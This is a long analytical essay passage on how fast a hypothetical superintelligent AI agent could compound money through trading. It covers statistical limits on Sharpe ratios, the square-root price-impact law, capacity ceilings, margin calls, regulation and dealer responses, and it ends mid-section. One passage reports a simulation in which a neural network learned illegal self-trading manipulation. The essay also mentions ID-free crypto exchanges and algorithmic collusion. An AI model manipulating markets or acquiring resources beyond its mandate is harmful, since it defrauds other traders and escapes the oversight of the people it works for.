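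On either set of figures, the gap is the difference between a very good investor and a trader who gets rich almost immediately. Competition doesn't close it, because today's traders can't tell which mispricings are real. An agent that could tell would find a lot of money that its rivals had missed.

The figure of 4.8 is unreliable, though. Da and colleagues estimate it by adding up the squares of all the measured ratios and subtracting what noise alone would contribute, which is the number of shares divided by the number of years of data. The strategies that held every eligible share held 2,833 on average, so with five years of data the noise contributes about 567. A true ratio of 4.8 adds only 23. If the allowance for noise were 4% too small, that error could account for all of the 23. In some periods the estimate was negative and they counted it as zero, which raises the average. The achievable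 ratios are more reliable because they come from simulated trading on returns that had not yet been used to build the strategies.

### What more intelligence could add

The simplest strategy in the test bets on each share in proportion to its measured edge. Its Sharpe ratio should be roughly

S = S*² / √(S*² + N/T)

With S* = 4.8, 2,833 shares and five years of data, the formula gives a ratio of 0.95, not very far from the 0.70 the strategy achieved. To reach a ratio of 3, the trader would need about 78 years of returns, with the same shares mispriced throughout. Faster computers wouldn't help, because computing power doesn't appear in the formula. The sophisticated strategy gets more out of the same data than the simple one, but the theoretical limit applies to it too.

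A better theory could take the place of decades of data. Suppose the agent understands companies well enough to rule out four fifths of the shares as fairly priced, without discarding any mispriced ones. This divides N by five, which has the same effect in the formula as multiplying T by five. The ratio rises from 0.95 to about 2, and growth from 57% a year to about sevenfold a year.

The test gives some evidence of how much good ideas are worth. Da and colleagues repeated it with 49 industry portfolios and 1,273 portfolios of shares that have some trait in common, such as high profits relative to assets. Their best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.71. But finance researchers discovered many of those traits only towards the end of the period. When the strategy could use each trait only from the year after its publication, the ratio fell to 0.61. If a trader in 1970 had already thought of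 all the traits, their money might therefore have grown more than fourfold a year instead of by 20%.

That comparison overstates the advantage of the trader with foresight, because researchers tend to publish the traits that happened to work in past data. Competitors may also have reduced the profits after reading about these traits. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, found that the average edge after publication was close to zero if investors had to decide how much to bet using only data from before publication. So the difference between 0.61 and 1.71 is probably an upper limit on what knowing these particular ideas early would have been worth. A superintelligent agent might have better ideas than finance professors, but this test doesn't measure what those ideas would be worth.

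A better type of model can also help. The theoretical limit assumes that edges are steady and everything else is noise, but some of that noise may contain patterns that a different model could learn. In a study listed in papers.cool's *Statistical Finance* (2026), Peng and Wang compared neural networks for choosing shares. On new data, a standard deep network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.89, a shallow one 1.92, and a deep network that refined the shallow one's predictions 2.07. These ratios may include rewards for bearing market-wide risks, which Da and colleagues remove, so they don't show that anyone has exceeded the limit.

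The limit also doesn't apply to information from outside the price history. If the agent worked out the result of a drug trial from other companies' data, it wouldn't need to know how the drug maker's shares had moved over the previous five years. The limit doesn't apply to faster trading either. Da and colleagues note that their analysis isn't aimed at traders who replace a large part of their portfolio every day. They mention a neural network that achieved a much higher ratio by trading on price reversals over days or weeks. Its profits may have been partly payment for making it easier for others to trade.

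### Whether the market solves hard problems

Even with unlimited data, computing power might still limit traders. Maymin's claim that markets are efficient only if P = NP rests on this possibility. His proof that finding the best trading rule is hard requires several assets and a limited budget, because a computer can quickly find the best rule for a single asset.

Suppose a trader has $100 and expects three shares to rise. One costs $60 and should gain $7, and the other two cost $50 each and should gain $5 each. The trader can afford either the first share or the other two, and should buy the other two because together they should gain $10. Computer scientists call this kind of choice the knapsack problem. Anyone can check every combination of three shares, but thousands of shares have far too many combinations to check, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one.

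But a trader doesn't need the best combination, because fast methods get within 1% of it. A trader who can buy part of a share avoids the difficulty altogether by buying the $60 share and spending the other $40 on four fifths of a $50 share, for an expected gain of $11. A fund that buys thousands of shares at a time is in nearly the same position. Maymin replies that approximations matter little in finance because even one overlooked strategy can be very valuable. But the hard part of this problem is dividing the budget among mispricings the trader has already found, so its difficulty is no reason to think that mispricings stay hidden.

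He also argues in the other direction, that an efficient market could solve any problem in NP. Suppose a logic puzzle has conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". For each condition, a trader places three linked orders, to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, at slightly better prices than the market offers. The exchange cancels the other two orders as soon as one is filled. If there is some way to fill one order from every group at a profit, traders in an efficient market should find it, and the filled orders reveal the solution.

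When Maymin wrote, exchanges didn't offer linked orders across different shares. The scheme also doesn't seem to stop the market from buying A to satisfy one condition and selling A to satisfy another, which would make "a" both true and false. More importantly, it requires traders to find every possible profit, however much computation this takes. Few economists believe markets are that efficient. A market that is efficient only in Jensen's weaker sense could leave the puzzle unsolved, because solving it might cost more than it earned.

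Maymin tested one prediction of his theory, that markets become less efficient as price records grow. He used published results for momentum, a strategy of buying the shares that have risen most in recent months and selling short those that have fallen most. Over a typical six-month holding period, the strategy lost 6.6% between 1927 and 1940, then gained 3.7% between 1941 and 1965 and 5.1% between 1965 and 1989, while the database grew from 125,000 monthly records to 1.75 million. The trend fits the prediction, but there are only three periods, and the first includes the Great Depression.

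In *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, Maymin (2026) builds on the earlier result to conclude that no market can be both efficient and competitive. He argues that firms can fix prices together only if they can detect cheating, which is itself a hard computational problem. His conclusion is no stronger than the earlier proof it relies on.

P versus NP remains an open question, but even a proof that P equals NP might matter little to traders, because it wouldn't give them any more data.

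### How many bits a fortune takes

Weinberger approaches computing power differently, by measuring what a message is worth to a particular trader. If the message changes the trader's probabilities for the possible outcomes from q₁, q₂, … to p₁, p₂, …, its value in bits is

p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + …

and the trader's "pragmatic information" is the average of this over all the messages that might arrive. Weinberger shows that the simplest type of computer, which has a fixed number of internal states, can extract only a limited amount however long the message is. More powerful machines may extract more from the same message, but they may also take longer.

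The number of bits a trader gains determines how fast their money can grow. In an even-money bet, a trader who learns the outcome for certain gains one bit and can double their money. A trader who learns that the chance of winning is 50.75%, Robert Mercer's figure for Renaissance, gains about 0.00016 bits. If they bet the optimal amount under Kelly's rule, their money grows by about 0.011% per bet in the long run.

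Growing 90-fold in a year therefore takes only about 6.5 bits. The daily rises and falls of 1,000 shares contain up to 252,000 bits a year, so the agent would have to predict only about one part in 39,000 of that information. Da and colleagues' best strategies, however, extracted only about half a bit a year. Weinberger concludes that prices are normally efficient relative to traders' computers, but doesn't estimate how many more bits a better computer could find.

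No agent could be sure of profiting in every conceivable market. For any fixed trading program, one can imagine a market that always moves against it. *Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (Svozil, 2026) contains an argument of this type. The paper also says that strategies which work in practice depend on temporary market conditions, so automating them increases the risk of extreme losses. However, a superintelligent agent doesn't need a universal strategy, because it could change its program when conditions changed, as long as it noticed in time.

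### Chaos and the outcomes nobody can foresee

Some events are unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even this mind could not make perfect measurements, and in a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome completely.

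AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. Nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point. Even before that limit, a player who measures the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely can predict only about four more bounces.

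People often extend this argument to share prices, which depend on the weather, elections and millions of human decisions. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that prediction has limits (weather forecasts fail after about two weeks) but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. In a discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that an AI can be far from omniscient and still far better than humans. Another suggested that a good AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A trader can do the same by betting only where it has an advantage, and a small advantage is enough if it can bet often.

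This reply works only if some advantage remains, and chaos eventually removes even a weak ability to predict. Each bounce of the pinball destroys about 2.3 bits of information, and once none is left, even the best player is guessing. If next year's oil price depends on storms that haven't formed yet, a superintelligent agent may know how often such storms occur, but other traders know that too.

But much of the news that moves prices is about things that have already happened. A company has made its quarterly sales before it reports them, and the result of a drug trial exists before the company announces it. Chaos doesn't prevent an agent from working out such facts from the traces they leave, so the argument from chaos, though strong against forecasts of distant events, is weak here.

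### A test on prices that nobody has seen

To measure how much of the gap intelligence closes, researchers could give several copies of the agent the same price history that the best method in Da and colleagues' test had, and let them trade on paper for the next few years. One copy would see only prices, without names or dates. A second would also see company names and public documents, and a third would get data that most traders lack. If the first did no better than the statistical method, the agent's extra intelligence would have helped it find nothing more in the prices. Any advantage of the second or third would show how much theories and new information helped. The trading has to take place after the agent's training data ends, because a model that has read about a crash can appear to predict it.

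How long this takes depends on how good the agent is. A true Sharpe ratio of 3 could be distinguished from 0.7 after about nine months, but a ratio of 1.4 would need about eight years. The test may take longer in real markets, where volatility comes in bursts and extreme returns are common. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula for the error in a measured Sharpe ratio that allows for both. Running the test in several countries at once would shorten it, to the extent that their markets move independently.

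Success stories can't replace such a test. Founders of AI forecasting companies describe spectacular winnings in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but those who lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even a successful test would measure only the agent's forecasts, because paper trades don't move prices.

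## How trading size limits the speed of growth

Large traders try to limit price impact by splitting an order into small pieces and trading them over hours or days, so that new sellers have time to arrive. This reduces the impact but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining impact follows a similar pattern in almost every market researchers have studied.

### The square-root law

Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give the average price movement that an order causes as

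I = Y s √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the value of all trading in the asset on a normal day, s is the price's daily volatility, and Y is a constant near 1. If Y is 1, then for a share with $1 billion of daily trading and a volatility of 2%, an order for $10 million moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for $40 million moves it by about 0.4%. The total cost of moving the price grows faster than the order. The larger order moves the price twice as far and the trader pays the worse price on about four times as many shares, so the total cost of the movement is about eight times as high.

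Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce an order's effect on the price. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, an order that makes up 1% of trading while it lasts moves the price about as much as an order of the same total size that is spread over ten times as long and makes up 0.1%. They describe the law as typical for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's trading.

The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used eight years of Tokyo exchange records that show which trading desk sent each order. The paper estimated the power of Q instead of assuming a square root, and found an average of 0.489 across 2,299 measurements on all the heavily traded shares. The gap from 0.5 is about what the method would produce by chance if the true power were exactly 0.5. The average for 1,293 individual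 traders was 0.493, so the law doesn't seem to depend much on who is trading. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, found a power of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders from the hedge fund Capital Fund Management.

The value of Y is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84 when measured stock by stock and 1.5 when measured trader by trader. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found 0.69 for Apple shares. The Apple data don't identify traders, so Vasaikar treated each run of mostly buying or mostly selling as one order. These runs also include other people's trades, and correcting for this halves the estimate to about 0.34.

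Researchers still disagree about why the square root appears, and the answer could matter to an agent that wants to hide. In *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), Bonart derives the law from the fact that past prices barely predict future ones. In this account, other traders learn to recognize a regular participant's orders and trade away any pattern those orders leave in the price. The participant's effect on the price then behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

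Bouchaud and colleagues reply that traders in an anonymous market would struggle to pick out one participant's orders. In a model they solve, an undetected order costs less if the trader slows down, so hiding would save money. If the law did depend on traders recognising a participant's orders, it might also fail for an isolated order placed long after that participant's last one. But the trading records they know of don't seem to show this, so hiding probably wouldn't save the agent much.

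### The best order size

Suppose the agent has an edge E on a trade and the impact is a cost on every dollar of the order. Its profit is

Q × (E − Y s √(Q/V))

A tiny order keeps nearly all of the edge but earns it on very little money, while a huge order loses more to impact than the edge is worth. To find the best size, set the derivative with respect to Q to zero, which gives Y s √(Q/V) = 2E/3. The agent should keep buying until impact has taken two thirds of its edge. Hey and colleagues get the same fraction from a more detailed model in which the impact fades over time. Solving for Q gives

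best order = 4VE² / (9Y²s²)

The agent keeps the remaining third of the edge on each dollar, so

profit = 4VE³ / (27Y²s²)

For the share in the example, with Y = 1, an edge of 0.1% supports a $1.1 million order and a profit of about $370. The last two columns of the table assume that the agent finds one such trade in each of 1,000 similar shares every trading day for a year (252 days).

| Edge | Best order | Profit per trade | Capital for 1,000 shares | Profit in a year |
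|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | $100,000 | $10 | $100 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 | $1.1 billion | $93 million |
| 0.2% | $4.4 million | $2,960 | $4.4 billion | $750 million |
| 0.5% | $28 million | $46,000 | $28 billion | $12 billion |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $111 billion | $93 billion |

The first row is roughly the edge of a trader who makes even-money bets on price moves of 2% and wins 50.75% of them, which is Robert Mercer's win rate. That trader would earn about $10 a day from a share like this. Making billions takes more frequent, cheaper or better trades.

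Doubling the agent's edge multiplies its profit by eight, because it can trade four times as much and earn twice as much on each dollar traded. Trading twice as many different stocks with the same edge only doubles the profit. For an agent that already has plenty of money, better forecasts are therefore worth much more than extra copies of itself that find more trades of the same quality.

Trading larger amounts also lowers the rate of return. With $10 million spread over the 1,000 shares and an edge of 0.1%, price impact takes only about 6% of the edge, and the agent earns roughly 24% a year before reinvesting. At the larger order size that earns the most dollars, it earns only about 8% on its capital.

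### What the formula leaves out

Most of the omissions make the profits in the table too high. Trading in a thousand stocks of this size would total $252 trillion a year, nearly five times the total for all US stocks in 2008. The order in the bottom row is also slightly larger than those for which researchers usually observe the law.

The formula also ignores the spread and fees. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) puts them at about 0.01% of the amount traded in liquid markets, or 0.02% for buying and then selling. That reduces an edge of 0.1% to 0.08%. Because profit depends on the cube of the edge, profit falls by almost half, to $190. Avellaneda and Lee assumed a cost of 0.1% for buying and then selling, which would eliminate the profit entirely.

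Selling also moves the price, but the formula counts impact only once. During a purchase, the average price movement is about two thirds of the final movement, so a trader who buys, waits for the impact to fade and then sells pays about four thirds of the final movement over the two trades. This cuts the profit given by the formula by 44%. An agent that buys the same share day after day may pay more, because part of the previous day's impact could still be in the price. Hey and colleagues' best estimate is that impact fades over about a fifth of a trading day, but a time ten times longer or shorter fits their data almost as well.

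Because Y is uncertain, the $370 trade could earn more or less. It would earn about $3,200 with Vasaikar's lower estimate of 0.34, and $165 with Sato and Kanazawa's trader-level average of 1.5.

The agent also has to estimate its edge accurately. If it overestimates its edge by 50%, it will trade 2.25 times the best amount, and price impact will cancel out the whole profit. If it underestimates its edge by 50%, it will trade a quarter of the best amount and still earn half of the maximum profit. Hey and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in mistakes about price impact. A trader who overestimates the cost of large orders gives up some profit, while one who underestimates it can lose money even when their forecasts are correct.

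### Why no arbitrage scales without limit

The limit doesn't depend on the exact square root. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) points out that a strategy has unlimited capacity if its costs are proportional to the amount traded, but finite capacity once price impact is included. Guasoni and Rásonyi (2015), in *Hedging, Arbitrage and Optimality with Superlinear Frictions*, prove the stronger result that if trading costs grow fast enough with trading speed, there is a ceiling on what any strategy can earn in a given period, even when a riskless arbitrage exists.

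The case of a single stock shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the stock's price is S and selling x shares a day costs Λx² in price impact. The seller then takes in Sx − Λx² a day. As x grows, this amount rises to a maximum of S²/(4Λ) and then falls. Nobody can take cash out of the market faster than that, so the most anyone can take out over a month or a year is also finite. Guasoni and Rásonyi call this maximum total the "market bound". It depends on the price and the trading costs but not on the strategy, so it is the same for a cleverer agent as for everybody else.

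Suppose a share trades at $100, and each million shares sold in a day lowers the average sale price by $1. The bound is then $2.5 billion a day, reached by selling 50 million shares at an average of $50. No sensible trader would do that, and the calculation counts the cash from short sales but not the cost of buying the shares back. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited arbitrage but does little to show whether the real ceiling is a million dollars or a trillion.

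The theorem's costs depend on trading speed, whereas the square-root law's depend on order size. The same reasoning still applies to an agent that places a new order every day, because doubling the size of each day's order multiplies its trading cost by 2.8.

### When compounding turns into a salary

Suppose the agent earns the forum commenter's 2% a day and reinvests everything, but can't make more than $1 million a day. It reaches that limit when it has $50 million, which takes about 430 trading days starting from $10,000, or about 81 starting from $10 million. After that, its fortune grows by a fixed $1 million a day instead of 2%.

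| Ceiling on daily profit | Fortune at which it binds | Time from $10,000 to $1 billion | Time from $10 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5 million | 41 years | 39 years |
| $1 million | $50 million | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
| $10 million | $500 million | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| None | – | 2.3 years | 11 months |

If the agent's profit is capped at $1 million a day, starting with a thousand times as much money saves it about 350 trading days. Raising the cap tenfold saves more than twice as many days for an agent that starts with $10,000. People who argue about whether an AI could grow a small account quickly may therefore be focusing on something less important than the cap, at least if the target is a billion dollars.

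In practice the rate of return would decline gradually rather than suddenly. If it declines as the square-root law implies, with the same final profit ceiling of $1 million a day, growth from $10,000 takes about three months longer. According to the profit formula, reaching that ceiling would take about 340 trades a day with an edge of 0.2%, or 22 with an edge of 0.5%, each in a different share with $1 billion of daily trading.

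### A fund that stopped growing

Renaissance's Medallion fund has a similar ceiling, but a much higher one. It holds thousands of positions at a time, some for up to a week or two, and averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 with no losing years, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). Finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at that rate would have become $398.7 million. By the same calculation, $1 million would have become almost $4 trillion, but nobody could have put that much money into Medallion's trades.

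Oster and Burton (2024), in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*, write that James Simons believed the algorithms of Renaissance's Medallion fund would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors entirely in 2005 and paid out profits every year, which kept the fund at around $10 billion. Between 2010 and 2018, Medallion returned more than 29% every year after fees. If its owners had left all the money in and returns had not fallen as the fund grew, $10 billion would have become about $99 billion.

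A return of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, or about $26 million per trading day. A witness told the US Senate, in testimony posted on the Tax Policy Center's website, that the Renaissance funds made more than 30 million trades a year. If most of those were Medallion's, the fund earned roughly $200 per trade, although one trade may be a small part of a larger order.

Medallion borrows, so its positions are larger than its capital. Bawa (2026), in *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent*, reports gross assets of $61.2 billion from a July 2026 filing. That figure includes assets bought with borrowed money, so it doesn't mean that investors' capital has grown sixfold.

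Nobody outside Renaissance can be sure that price impact is why the firm limits Medallion's size. But Renaissance charged Medallion's investors up to 44% of profits, so it had a strong incentive to accept more money if the strategy could use it. Instead, it opened other funds with different strategies to outsiders. In 2018 two of them returned 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%.

A superintelligent agent might reach a higher limit than Medallion. If it made the same trades with twice the edge, the formula implies eight times the profit, or about $53 billion a year, on positions four times as large. That would be more than Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue, so the agent would take a large part of the whole trading industry's profits. It would still earn a steady amount each year, without further compounding.

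Much smaller investors run into the same problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early form of digital money, put about a tenth of a personal portfolio into options that would pay off if US shares fell, shortly before the COVID crash of 2020. They returned about ten times their cost. Dai then traded more or less full time for a couple of years, and estimates that the portfolio grew about ninefold in six years, while the S&P 500 gained 127%. Dai cut back partly because the portfolio had become too large for smaller opportunities. Dai could no longer buy or sell enough of a small company's shares or options without moving the price.

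Dai's figures are rough and don't rule out luck, but the formula suggests why trades in small companies reach their size limit so quickly. If a company's shares trade $1 million a day with a volatility of 4%, the most profitable order for an agent with a 2% edge is only $111,000, which earns about $740. The limit would hardly affect an agent with $10,000, but one with $10 million would need 90 such trades at once to use all its money.

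### Running out of money before being right

Trading with other people's money adds a limit that depends on when the profit arrives. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that most arbitrageurs trade with money from investors who judge them by recent results. When a mispricing gets worse, it becomes a better opportunity, but the arbitrageur shows a loss and investors start to withdraw. The arbitrageur may then have to sell just when it would be most profitable to buy. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) similarly notes that an arbitrageur can become insolvent before a predictable mispricing is corrected.

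Lenders can have the same effect through a margin call, a demand for more money when a customer's losses leave too little capital behind a position. Suppose the agent has $1 million. It buys $10 million of one share and sells short $10 million of an equivalent share that costs 2% more. If the gap closes, it makes $200,000. But suppose its broker requires at least $800,000 of capital and the gap widens to 4.5% before closing. The agent has then lost $250,000 and must find more money at once or let the broker close the trade. If the broker closes it, the agent loses a quarter of its capital even though it correctly predicted that the gap would close.

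Long-Term Capital Management failed this way in 1998, on a much larger scale. The hedge fund, whose partners included the Nobel prize-winning economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, bought bonds that looked slightly cheap and sold short similar ones that looked slightly expensive. The price gaps were so small that it had to borrow heavily to earn a good return. At the end of 1997 it returned about $2.7 billion to investors because it saw fewer opportunities, but it kept its positions about as large. It entered 1998 with roughly $4.7 billion of capital and more than $120 billion of assets.

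Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the gaps widened. Other firms held similar positions and were selling too. The fund lost more than $4 billion within a few months, and in September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and brokers to take over the fund by putting in $3.6 billion. The new owners had enough money to wait, and closed the positions gradually without a loss.

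A superintelligent agent might foresee some crises, but better forecasts don't remove the problem if it bets for the fastest possible growth. Under Kelly's rule, a trader has a 50% chance of losing half its starting capital at some point, whether its Sharpe ratio is 1 or 10. A lender who pulls out after a 50% loss would therefore end half of these attempts. Betting half as much reduces the chance of that loss to one in eight.

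A forced sale is also unusually expensive. If volatility triples in a crisis and trading volume halves, the square-root law implies that the same order moves the price about four times as far. An agent that trades only its own money and doesn't borrow can avoid forced sales by waiting, though it will grow more slowly in good times.

### Accounts, limits and the law

The agent also needs access to the market. US brokers have to check a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and an AI has none of its own. It would need a person or company to open the account, or would be limited to decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, many of which don't check identity. A willing firm solves this on the first day and also has credit, data and direct connections to exchanges, which an agent with a new account might need months or years to obtain.

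Brokers with direct access to US exchanges must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range, and stop the whole market for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. These rules would interrupt an agent that traded very aggressively but rarely affect one whose orders were a tenth of a percent of daily volume.

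Position limits matter more in futures than in shares. US regulators cap speculative positions in 25 commodities, such as wheat and crude oil, and exchanges set limits on other contracts. The agent can't get around a cap by opening more accounts, because regulators add together all the accounts a trader controls. US law sets no general cap on how many of a company's shares a trader may own, but anyone who passes 5% has to disclose the stake publicly, so competitors would learn what the agent thinks of the company. For most large companies, an agent that sizes its trades by the square-root law would stop buying long before it owned 5%.

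Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, takes one business day in the United States. An agent with a small account and no credit generally has to wait for one trade to settle before it can safely reuse the proceeds. If it makes 0.2% on each trade, it would have to turn over its money ten times to earn 2% in a day, so it needs a broker that will lend. A trading firm has such credit, but it must still leave deposits to cover unsettled trades. In January 2021, a sudden demand for larger deposits led the broker Robinhood to stop customers from buying more shares in GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price was soaring.

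One way around price impact is to profit from moving the price, but manipulation law prohibits this. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put a small neural network into a simulated market with 20,000 amateur traders and rewarded it only for the final value of its portfolio. It learned to buy for about 26 days, push the price up for another 38 by placing buy and sell orders at the same time, and then sell over about 130 days. Trading with oneself to create false activity is illegal in most markets. The designers had made this tactic available and assumed that it would raise the price, so the network only had to discover how to use it.

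The network's average gain was 38% over 2,000 trading days, or about 4% a year, and it made slightly more when Zhou and colleagues removed the price effect of the matching orders. Its size also limited its earnings, which were highest with the second smallest of the four amounts of capital they tried. A superintelligent agent could probably manipulate a market far more profitably than the network did, but the firm trading for it would have to be willing to break the law and would leave a record of every order with the exchange.

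## What happens when other traders respond

The square-root law gives an order's average effect on the price if other traders behave as before, but traders who keep losing money change their behavior. Dealers, also known as market makers, tend to react soonest, because they offer to buy and sell all day and usually can't choose who accepts. When a dealer offers a share at $100, anyone who knows it is worth more will be among the keenest to buy. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and a dealer that suffers from it widens its spread or withdraws. A successful agent therefore reduces its own opportunities to trade profitably.

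### How dealers protect themselves

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) sets out the standard model. In it, a dealer knows that some customers are better informed but can't tell which ones, and competition keeps the dealer's expected profit on every trade at zero.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $99 or $101, with equal probability, and one order in ten comes from an agent that knows which. The other customers buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. An order to buy raises the probability that the share is worth $101 from 50% to 55%, since the agent buys only in that case. To break even, the dealer has to charge buyers $100.10 and, by the same reasoning, pay sellers only $99.90. If half the orders came from the agent, the prices would be $100.50 and $99.50.

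All of the agent's profit comes from the dealer's other customers, who can stop trading. Suppose 1,000 of them would each trade one share if trading were free. The most each will pay to trade varies, spread evenly between zero and 50 cents. The dealer then has to find a spread at which its gains from these customers cover its losses to the agent.

| Agent's orders (one share each) | Dealer's spread | Other customers who still trade | Agent's profit |
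|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 cents | 894 | $47 |
| 100 | 23 cents | 770 | $89 |
| 150 | 40 cents | 600 | $120 |
| 167 | 50 cents | 497 | $125 |
| 180 | none breaks even | 0 | $0 |

At 172 or more orders, the dealer stops trading because any spread wide enough to cover the losses drives away the customers who would have paid it. The agent earns most at 167 orders, only five short of the cutoff, and a real agent wouldn't know exactly where the cutoff was.

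Wide spreads may not last, however. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) argues that the link between informed traders and wide spreads needs modifying when the spread is followed over time. The dealer learns from the orders it receives. If one order in ten is informed, the dealer needs about 15 more buys than sells to be 95% sure that the share is worth $101, which typically takes around 150 orders. If half are informed, it needs only three more buys than sells, which takes about six orders. The spread then narrows because the dealer has little left to learn. An agent that trades heavily on one discovery therefore reveals it faster and soon needs another.

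On most exchanges, dealers can't see who sent an order. Where they know their customers, as in much currency and bond trading, they can give the agent worse prices than they give everyone else, or stop giving it quotes. The agent could respond by becoming a dealer itself, and its knowledge would help it avoid bad trades.

### Losers leave and rivals copy

Other investors also respond, though more slowly. Money flows to the traders with the best results, so humans who do worse than an AI lose their funding and leave the market, according to a speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (*Monsters in the deep?*, 2024). This has already happened in the fastest kinds of trading. Early in his career, Hall would prepare several possible trades before the US employment figures came out and then rush to make the right one. He says no sensible human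 now expects to profit systematically that way.

An agent that drives out weaker traders is left with stronger ones, and it also attracts imitators. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an essay on AI and investing, gives the example of a clumsy seller whose orders would normally push a share down by 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern buys when the share has fallen 0.5% and sells after it recovers. Price records then show a fall of only 0.5%. A rival who studies them may notice this and start buying slightly earlier, when the share is down 0.45%.

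The essay then gives the first trader a choice between making $1 million a year, with a 50% chance each year that somebody copies the trade, and making $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profit, the aggressive approach earns an average of $2 million in total and the cautious one $2.5 million. But the cautious approach's average total doesn't exceed the aggressive one's until the eighth year, so an agent in a hurry should trade aggressively and accept that it will soon have to find a new trade.

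### AI that learns only from prices

How well could AI traders do against humans who know how they trade? Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, answer with proofs instead of simulations. In their model, everybody trades a single asset whose value v changes at random from one round to the next. A trader who buys an amount x at price p earns

(v − p)x − (γ/2)x²

where the second term is a trading cost that grows with the square of the position. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.

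Each human trader receives a private signal equal to the true value plus a random error. Naive humans, whom the paper calls "cursed", use their own signal correctly but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's. Strategic humans take the price into account. A level-1 trader assumes the other strategic traders are naive, a level-2 trader assumes they are level 1, and so on. A fully strategic human carries this reasoning to its limit and reads the price correctly.

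The AI traders get no signal. Each one chooses a rule that sets how much to buy at every possible price, and keeps a score for each rule based on its profits. It picks high-scoring rules more often but goes on trying the others, a method known as Q-learning. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AIs end up with the same rule even if they start with different ones:

x = (E[v | p] − p) / γ

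Here E[v | p] is the best estimate of the asset's value that anybody could make from the price alone. A fully strategic human uses the same formula, with an estimate based on the price and the private signal together. The human's expected profit is higher by the average of

(E[v | p, signal] − E[v | p])² / (2γ)

which is always positive. The human knows everything that the AI knows and one thing more, so no amount of learning from prices closes the gap.

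The AI beats naive humans only in a narrow range of conditions. If noise trading is heavy, prices are too erratic to learn from and the naive humans win. If noise trading is light enough, the AI wins when the private signals are neither very precise nor very vague. When the signals are very precise, the humans do well without looking at the price, and when the signals are very vague, so little information reaches the price that the AI has nothing to learn from it.

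AIs may beat naive human traders and still make little money. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of traders are naive humans, 30% are strategic humans and 40% are AIs. When the strategic humans are fully strategic and the asset's volatility is set to 1, they make an average profit of about 0.061 per round after trading costs. The naive humans lose 0.043, and the AIs make about 0.0001.

The paper also proves that profit per AI falls to zero as more AIs use the learned rule, because their combined orders push the price to the value they all estimate. With fully strategic humans, profit per AI is proportional to 1/(ψ + φ)², where ψ is the number of humans and φ the number of AIs. If AIs outnumber humans ten to one, each AI makes about 3% of what it would make if there were only as many AIs as humans, and their combined profit is about a third as large.

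These results assume that the AI has no private information and no market power (each AI is too small to move the price). Dou and colleagues make these assumptions deliberately, to isolate the value of learning from prices. A superintelligent agent might have both advantages. If it worked out the result of a drug trial before anyone else, it would hold the private signal, and humans would be trying to learn from the price. The proof would then favour the agent, because the advantage goes to whoever has more information. The proof is strong evidence against an agent that only studies price charts, but weak evidence against one that also reads everything else.

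### Algorithms that hold back together

Competition between AIs may be weaker than that model suggests. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few AI speculators know the asset's true value, so their difficulty is competition from each other rather than a lack of information.

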